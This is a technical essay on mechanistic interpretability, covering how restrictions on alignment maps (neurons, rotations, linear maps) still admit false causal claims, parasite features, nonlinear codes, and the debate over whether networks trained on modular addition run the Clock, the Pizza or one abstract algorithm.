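Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the appropriate restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables linearly. In the Pythia experiments they lean towards linear maps, because their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. They admit that they cannot justify this preference formally, and that the linear maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

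## Does limiting the map to neurons, rotations or linear maps leave only true claims?

Allowing only simple maps does not rule out every false claim, though it is an obvious response if unrestricted maps can match any network that solves a task with any algorithm for it. The strictest common limit matches variables with groups of neurons. A looser one allows rotations, and a still looser one allows every invertible linear map. Each limit admits claims that conflict with one another or with other evidence, and each rejects some networks that contain the algorithm's variables.

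### Groups of neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible match between neurons and variables. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed exclusive or, which is the final agreement check in hierarchical equality with yes and no swapped.

One search started from the network. It listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then every way to read the circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. It found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each. The other search started from two candidate algorithms and tried matching the algorithms' variables to every group of neurons. It found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

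The limit does rule out some algorithms. In another network trained on the same task, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for exclusive or and found a perfect match for only four. But the number of explanations grows quickly with the network's size. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts did not single one out either.

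Several explanations can fit the same network without conflicting. A network that computes both equalities also fits "left equality first", which describes the same process in less detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals only if they have the same purpose and level of detail but propose different algorithms or different locations.

Even so, some of these rivals look harmless. For example, two of the four formulas that passed differ only in that yes and no are swapped in their inner variables. One works out "not both" and "at least one", then answers yes if both hold. The other works out "both" and "neither", then answers yes if neither holds.

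The paper also lists all 24 readings of one circuit. Each reading consists of a threshold for each neuron, which separates 0 from 1, and a gate that explains the result. The 24 readings use only six sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds give every neuron the same value on every input. Their gates differ only on combinations of values that no input produces, such as "not both" being false while "neither" is true. An experimenter could force that combination and see which gate is right.

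One neuron counts as "not both inputs are 1" under one threshold and as "neither input is 1" under another. These readings conflict less than they seem to. The neuron's activation falls into three bands, for two, one or no inputs equal to 1, so it tracks how many inputs are 1. Both readings are rough versions of that count. The search could not return the count itself because it allowed only yes-or-no variables.

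The totals therefore overstate the number of real conflicts. Two descriptions really conflict only if no relabelling converts the inner variables of one into those of the other, as with the two algorithms for "(a and b) or (b and c)" in the earlier experiments with nonlinear maps. The totals don't show how many conflicts are of this kind, but they do show that a perfect IIA need not settle which description is right when the map is limited to groups of neurons, even though that limit is strict enough to reject the AND network with its 20-degree rotation.

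### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Rotations would admit the AND network, but they also let a researcher combine directions that play no joint role in the computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

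The third neuron seems to carry the signal. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in part of its hidden state from a run on 5.

| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden state | Output |
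|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the halfway direction works as well as copying the third neuron. The first neuron supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the rotation passes half of that difference to the second neuron, whose value is multiplied by 2 in the output. Copying the first and second neurons completely has no effect.

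Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about two people and a gift. They used DAS to look for a single direction that records which name came first, once in the residual stream and once among the 3,072 hidden neurons of a nearby feed-forward layer. That layer adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its hidden neurons have no effect on its output. They measured the percentage by which each intervention reduced the right name's log-odds lead over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that the two names became equally likely.

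| Copied from the other sentence | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the original answer. If the layer normally relayed the order of the names, copying all of it should have changed the answer at least as much as copying one direction in it. The layer could contain two signals that usually cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because similar pairs would then have to exist in every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model.

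### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first take the third neuron of the copying network, which was supposed to be the genuine route, and test it by removing the disconnected part of its direction. A change at right angles to (0, 2, 1) doesn't affect the output, so the neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, not to 5, so the test would reject the genuine route.

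This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define copying along a direction with a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall larger. The halfway direction also gives 5 with the same rescaling. Without it, the halfway direction gives 2.6, which is better than the third neuron's result. Either way, the test does not show that the third neuron is genuine and the halfway direction is not.

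A symmetry of the network explains this failure. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer can make the halfway direction an axis. That axis holds about 0.71x, and the output weights it by about 1.41. Of the other two axes, one is disconnected and the other dormant. Because the hidden layer is linear, the rotation is an exact symmetry. A claim must at least survive exact symmetries, which rules out saying that the third neuron carries x but the halfway direction does not. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways.

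A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. No symmetry of a transformer mixes the two, so the claim that the feed-forward layer carries the order of the names can be false.

Wu and colleagues also object that an intervention that changes only 4.2% of the answers has failed to find the variable. They point out that a model could lose half of its lead without changing any answer, for example if its probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and one part may matter without being decisive. The loss was substantial in this case. The average lead corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves about 6 to 1.

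But the objection succeeds for a researcher who reports only alignments with a high IIA, because that researcher would never have reported this direction. The same paper's experiment on factual recall has a similar weakness, because it learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction shows only that the model can return the source's answer, and that it may not work for any other fact. So these cases leave open whether a linear map with a high IIA on new examples can be wrong.

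### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such maps can be wrong. It starts with a thought experiment about English grammar. A competent model produces "the key is" and "the keys are", so some direction in its hidden state controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a researcher can pick a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction for number. Copying the value along that direction from one input to another then makes the subject's gender control the verb's number.

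They call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, to a steering direction, which changes the output when someone pushes the hidden state along it. The model can use both directions in ordinary operation, and only the link between them is spurious. For example, a real model uses the discriminative direction, gender, to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the steering direction whenever a subject is plural. The directions in the copying network are a special case in which one has no effect and the other never varies.

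To see why linear maps are so permissive, let h_b and h_s be the hidden states for the base and the source. Copying one coordinate under an invertible linear map changes the base state to

h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w.

The map reads the difference along r and writes it along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. A general linear map only requires r · w = 1, so w can also have a component of any size at right angles to r. The map can then read gender and write number, with as much amplification as is required.

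The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which such a map exists. Every state in one class must lie above a threshold δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and every state in the other class below −δ_disc. Along the steering direction, states above δ_steer must always produce one behaviour and states below −δ_steer the other. The two directions must not coincide, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

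The gap is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states in the same class, and max is the largest distance from zero along the steering direction.

For example, suppose the gender coordinate is between 1.9 and 2.1 for feminine subjects and between −2.1 and −1.9 for masculine ones. The number coordinate is −1 for all of them, and the verb is plural when that coordinate is above 0.5 and singular when it is below −0.5. With δ_disc at 1.8, the left side is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 1.5/3.6 ≈ 0.42, so the condition holds. A map can add the difference between two sentences' gender coordinates to the number coordinate. Copying from a feminine to a masculine sentence then moves the number coordinate from −1 to about 3, and the verb becomes plural. Copying between two masculine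 sentences moves it by at most 0.2, and the verb stays singular.

A rotation can't amplify the difference, so a second theorem, which covers rotations, has stricter conditions. A 45-degree rotation adds half the difference in gender to the number coordinate, which in the example moves it from −1 to about 1. That is still enough. If the gender coordinate were only about 0.5 and −0.5, the rotation would move the number coordinate to about −0.5 and fail. A linear map could still succeed by doubling the difference.

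The first theorem also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers, which its statement leaves out. If the base and the source are the same feminine sentence, no map changes the network's output, so the verb stays singular where the algorithm gives a plural.

### Gender and carrying

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender example on Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters. In their sentences, masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They trained the map on 400 pairs of these sentences. The map rotated the whole hidden state, then applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On 50 new pairs, it gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers.

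Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects in Pythia-1b, but limiting the map to rotations did not reliably prevent false claims in general. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation made the intended verb form about 13 times as likely relative to the other one, and the best combined map made it about 12 times as likely. In Qwen2-1.5b, the increase was about 8 times for the best rotation and 17 times for the best combined map.

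Pythia-1b's ordinary outputs don't match verbs to gender, so nobody would conclude from this that the model does. Two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying, because the claimed variable is plausible. The proposed algorithm adds the ones and the tens separately and records whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64, the ones add up to 11, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 91. In 18 + 11, it carries nothing. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

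A standard benchmark had listed the carry as a plausible variable, although rotations could not find it. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a coordinate that changed the answers as predicted on new sums. But they could also train new maps in the same layer so that the same difference between sums with and without a carry shifted the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, none of which makes sense for a carry. These maps were at least 96.6% accurate. Because the method can also produce these effects, its success in making a carry worth 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry.

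They also removed the two coordinates from the hidden state, which lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates instead left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over ten trials. The drop was slightly larger than random removal would usually cause, but much smaller than it would be if the model needed these coordinates to carry correctly. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence, not proof, because other parts of a language model can compensate for a removed part.

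### A test for parasites

To test for a parasite feature, Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the two input classes were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb number agreement, each class lay in the region where the output is its own verb form.

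They treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign that the directions are unrelated. This evidence is weak because the plane's coordinates come from a linear map, which can change angles. The position of the inputs relative to the output regions doesn't depend on the coordinates. In the two parasitic cases, both classes lay in an area where the output stayed the same. Copying both coordinates from one class to the other should therefore have little effect, even though copying only one changes the answer.

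The same thing happens in the numerical example, where copying gender and number together leaves the number coordinate at −1, and in GPT-2, where copying the whole feed-forward layer achieved less than copying one direction in it. Comparing a coordinate with a larger part of the hidden state that contains it is a useful check, unless the larger part also contains a signal that cancels a real variable.

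The diagnostic has other limits. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite as a link between causally independent directions, but they have no exact definition of independence for a deep network. They offer conditions that they think are generally sufficient, such as that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, but accept that two directions may be independent without meeting them. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since Llama may well represent the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate.

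### Codes that linear maps miss

Some networks store variables in such a form. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Each network reads one symbol at a time and has to keep the whole sequence in a single hidden state. The natural algorithm has one variable for each position, so they used a version of DAS to look for a separate set of coordinates for each variable.

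| Neurons | Sequences repeated correctly | Separate coordinates for each position | Separate coordinates for each pair of neighbours | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last three columns give the share of interventions that produced the right sequence. In the two smallest networks, linear interventions almost never worked, although the networks could do the task.

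Csordás and colleagues explain the small networks with what they call an onion code, in which all positions share the same directions but differ in scale. Decimal notation works similarly. The number 3.52 holds three digits, and no linear function of it returns the 5. But anyone who knows that the second digit is 5 can change it to 7 by adding 0.1 × (7 − 5). Their intervention likewise subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new symbol's vector, both at the position's scale.

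This map is nonlinear, but it is restricted to one learned vector for each symbol and a simple rule for how scale depends on position. Independent evidence for it comes from the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters each neuron. In a network with 64 neurons, the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, which would produce the shrinking scales. In one with 1,024 neurons, different gates close sharply at different times, which reserves separate neurons for separate positions.

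The onion intervention also works 94% of the time in the largest networks, which have a linear code, so its success alone would not show which code a network uses. The failure of the linear search does not seem to come from a defect in DAS, because DAS succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input.

### Curves, and more variables than neurons

A rotation can isolate a circular code as long as a variable may occupy more than one coordinate. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states for each answer. The averages for weekdays and for months each lay in order around a loop, while those for letters and ages lay along open curves.

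They compared the distance between two answers in the hidden states with the distance between the model's output probabilities for them, measured along a curve fitted to those outputs.

| Answers | Correlation, measured along the curve of hidden states | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

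Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. This is because the straight line leaves the curve. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, for example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only about 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies.

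*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts numbers drawn from a bell curve. Moving the model's hidden state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Moving it along the curve that the hidden states form kept the spread close to 100.

These findings count against the assumption that each variable has one direction and that every point along it is a meaningful value. They count less against allowing rotations, because an interchange intervention replaces one actual value on the circle with another and never uses the points between them. Researchers have also proposed that numbers are encoded on a helix, which combines a circle with a straight axis. A helix could record a number's last digit and its size together, and a rotation can isolate the three coordinates it needs.

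Superposition is harder to accommodate because the network stores more variables than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where changing one inevitably affects the others. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, raising one variable by 1 lowers the reading along each of the other two by 0.5. A ReLU turns these negative readings into 0, so the next layer still gets the correct values as long as only one variable is active at a time.

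No alignment map, linear or nonlinear, can give each of these three variables its own coordinate, because the map returns only as many coordinates as there are neurons. A researcher would have to either make a separate, approximate claim about each variable or change the definition to let the map return more coordinates.

### Which coordinates a map may mix

One can also limit which coordinates a map may mix, rather than limiting its shape. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider hidden states already divided into blocks of coordinates, with one variable of the algorithm for each block. They ask which rewritings of the hidden state preserve every match between a block and its variable. This means that each variable still depends on one group of coordinates, and setting that group to fixed values still sets the variable.

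Their theorem allows any invertible function within a block, however nonlinear, followed by any reordering of coordinates that have the same possible values, as long as the researcher keeps track of where each block's coordinates have gone. Every such rewriting preserves every match between blocks and variables, and any other rewriting breaks at least one. Replacing a circle's two coordinates with an angle and a radius therefore preserves every match if both coordinates belong to the same block. A slight rotation that mixes two blocks breaks at least one match, even though a limit to linear maps would allow it.

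Mixing variables causes trouble because setting one variable to a fixed value can then require a rule that depends on another. Suppose one block holds L and another holds R, and we replace L in the first block with whether L and R agree. Setting L to yes now means copying R into the first block, because when L is yes, the two agree exactly when R is yes. Zaghw and colleagues use the same example in the form of exclusive or. Geiger, Harding and Icard's recoding of their circuit mixes variables in the same way.

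A rewriting that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular match. For example, in hierarchical equality with items 0 and 1, one block might hold w and x and the other y and z. Flipping both w and x whenever y is 1 makes the first block depend on the second, but w and x are still equal in exactly the same cases, so the match with L survives, though a match with w would not.

Zaghw and colleagues tried this on networks that compress artificial data into two blocks of two numbers each and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. When they translated edits to a block in the reference network into these four, block by block, the edits had nearly the intended effect in all of them. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without edits. The test was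 small, and the conditions were favourable because the networks' design matched the way the data had been generated.

The theorem assumes that the blocks and their exact match with the algorithm are given. It provides no method for finding them, and it also applies when the match depends on a parasite feature. For example, if a block's apparent meaning comes from a spurious link between gender and number, every permitted rewriting preserves that link.

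## Do networks trained on modular addition run one algorithm or several?

Modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, is a standard test case for researchers who study how trained networks compute. They disagree about how many algorithms these networks use. The first detailed account described one algorithm, the next found at least two, and two papers from 2025 argued for one again. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for calling two computations the same.

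### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method, which later researchers called the Clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Modulo 12, each step is worth 30 degrees, so 3 sits at 90 degrees and 5 at 150. The network stores an angle as a point whose coordinates are its cosine and sine, which gives (0, 1) for 3 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It then combines the points with the product formulas

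cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 3 and 5 the results are −0.5 and −0.87, the coordinates of the point at 240 degrees, which represents 8. Finally, each candidate answer gets a score (a logit), the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The answer 8 scores 1, its neighbours 7 and 9 score 0.87, and 2, on the opposite side, scores −1.

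With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart and their scores are almost equal, so the network uses several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns k times as far, so numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. When the network adds the scores from all its circles, only the right answer scores high on every one. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

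Scores built from those five cosines alone explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with these, the prediction error fell. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks modulo 59 and found that some of them avoid the multiplication. These networks average the two points and then double the angle of the midpoint. For 3 and 5 modulo 12, the midpoint is (−0.43, 0.75), which lies at 120 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, which is the angle for 8.

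The numbers 9 and 11 also add up to 8 modulo 12. Their midpoint lies at 300 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint, and doubling that angle gives 600 degrees, which is equivalent to 240 again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The disc inside the circle therefore divides into thin slices, two opposite ones for each answer, which is why Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza.

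A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). From a midpoint (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y|  and  (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

For 3 and 5 these are −0.32 and −0.61, a point at about 243 degrees. The nearest answer is still 8.

The Pizza fails for 0 and 6. Their points lie opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. The pair 1 and 7 has the same midpoint but a different sum, 8. The Clock works for 0 and 6 because it adds their angles, 0 and 180 degrees, to get 180 degrees, the angle for 6.

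No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints near the centre and get low scores. Using several circles compensates for this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network reduced to three circles still got every sum right.

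### Two ways to tell them apart

The two methods also give different scores. If w is the angle between successive numbers on a circle, candidate c scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza's scores shrink as the inputs a and b move apart on the circle. For individual circles in one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

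Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. It compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on a − b, as in the Pizza. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. If the network uses only the average of the two vectors, the responses are identical and the measure is 100%. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses differ.

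| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention, called a Pizza | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention, called a Clock | 33.4% | 0.85 |
| Ordinary attention, eight times as wide | 99.5% | 0.16 |

Constant attention always gives both inputs equal weight, so the attention step can't multiply them. As Zhong and colleagues moved gradually from constant to ordinary attention, the trained networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention, and one very wide network, found after several tries, used the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Some networks may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

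Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% met a strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that the circle is a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

Neither measure directly detects multiplication. Gradient symmetricity depends on angles between vectors in the residual stream. Because these transformers have no normalisation, any invertible linear map can be applied consistently throughout the stream without changing the network's outputs, and most such maps change angles. A gradient symmetricity of 100% stays the same under these maps, but a value of 33% could change considerably. Distance irrelevance doesn't have this problem because it uses only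 the scores, so it also can't identify the steps that produced them.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) constructs a network whose scores approach the Clock's formula, although no step multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Each neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, each shifted by its own random angle, and applies a ReLU. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network answers correctly tends to 1. Averaging over the random shifts brings the scores close to the formula by removing their dependence on a − b. Distance irrelevance would classify this network as a Clock.

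### The case for one algorithm

The first argument for a single algorithm starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. To add 3 and 5, one can add their remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Modulo 3, 0 + 2 is 2, which leaves the candidates 2, 5, 8 and 11. Modulo 4, 3 + 1 is 0, which leaves 0, 4 and 8. Only 8 is on both lists, so 8 is the sum. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced lists cosets.

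A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks use an approximate version of the procedure. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for numbers near some point on that frequency's circle, and the paper calls these numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and only the right answer lies in all of them.

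The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, four random frequencies for modulus 59, or eight for modulus 5,900, are enough to give the right answer at least a one-half probability of leading by a tenth of the maximum score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Replacing each first-layer neuron with the sum of a pure cosine of input a and a pure cosine of input b usually left accuracy unchanged. With modulus 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

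This account could have turned out false, and it doesn't cover every network. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of input vectors learn all the available frequencies instead of a few. But the account deliberately leaves out how a network combines the two angles, so it treats the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, much as a program can search a graph with either a queue or a linked list. Zhong and colleagues could accept this and still distinguish the two, because the abstract algorithm is related to the Clock and the Pizza as "left equality first" is related to the more detailed "both equalities".

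Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim: the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur in practice. They examine the first layer of neurons after attention, before the ReLU. Each neuron there is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

with shifts φ and ψ of its own. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the layer holds only the sum of the two points, and the inputs fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the layer keeps both points separately, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In a Clock they would form a circle, which neither case allows.

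Networks with ordinary attention had the disc. One of them was a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in its neurons for one frequency. The torus appeared in networks that receive the two vectors side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the results for the two kinds of attention were 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the results for the side-by-side networks.

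They also counted holes. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two and encloses a cavity. These counts don't change under any continuous map with a continuous inverse. This class of maps is far wider than the linear maps, but the counts still distinguish a disc from a circle. Because the 3,481 inputs are separate points, the count depends on treating nearby points as connected. The method also tends to miss small holes.

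Finding a disc inside a supposed Clock is strong evidence against the original description of that network. The evidence that the two kinds of attention lead to the same computation is more mixed. Networks with the two kinds differed by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference in their table. In an appendix, they conclude that both are "far from vector addition", although they report a vector-addition disc in both in the main text. In networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also carry an extra term in a + b, as multiplication would produce. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

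The figures from Nanda and colleagues don't fit a plain Pizza either. They projected the neuron activations onto the directions that the output weights use, and found that a cosine or sine of a + b alone explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each. If the Pizza formula held exactly, this share would be about 81%, because the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| adds variation. (Its mean is 2/π and its mean square is 1/2, and (2/π)² divided by 1/2 is 0.81.) Either a Clock or a torus could produce the higher figures, so they don't show that attention does the multiplying.

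Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also describe the side-by-side networks in the same way, arguing that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But that projection can't be undone, because it sends the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3), which are different points on the torus, to the same point on the disc. They further suggest that all these networks break up a single map, from the torus to the circle, in different ways. However, that map is just modular addition written in angles, so any network that starts from circles and gets the right answers computes it.

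### Irreducible representations and cosets

A similar dispute arose over a larger family of tasks, which involve groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. It doesn't matter where the brackets go, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five items also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

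Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised Clock. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It is irreducible if the matrices don't all preserve some smaller space, such as a single line. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different irreducible representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

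1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combination ab.
3. Multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, for each candidate c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as c's score.

The sum is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens if c equals ab. In modular addition, the sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

In a network trained on rearrangements of five items, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices. The product matrix accounted for 11% of the variance in the neurons devoted to the standard representation, but removing that 11% raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

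In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture and came to a different conclusion. An example of a coset here is the set of all rearrangements that move the item in place 5 to place 2. Suppose the rearrangement carried out first moves the item in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the item in place j to place 1. The item from place 5 then ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j. One of their example neurons adds two numbers that depend only on i and j.

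| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only if i = j. A ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Together the two neurons test whether i and j are equal, as pairs of neurons in the hand-set network for hierarchical equality do for w and x. The 25 tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, together identify the combined rearrangement.

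The two accounts are more similar than they appear. The results of the 25 tests, written as a 5-by-5 table of ones and zeros, form a matrix that represents the rearrangement. Removing the one direction that every rearrangement leaves unchanged gives the standard representation. A linear map plus a constant therefore turns the 16 entries of the standard matrix into the 25 test results, and another linear map turns them back.

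In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure in the weights that explains both sets of observations. They call it a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that is only reordered when multiplied by any matrix of a representation. The standard representation for five items has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For four items, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

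In the networks that fit their account, each of a neuron's two inputs measures how far one of these vectors, once shuffled, lies along a fixed direction. The shuffled vector is always one of five, so the input takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. The input is also a weighted sum of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that an input fits both earlier descriptions exactly when it comes from a ρ-set in this way.

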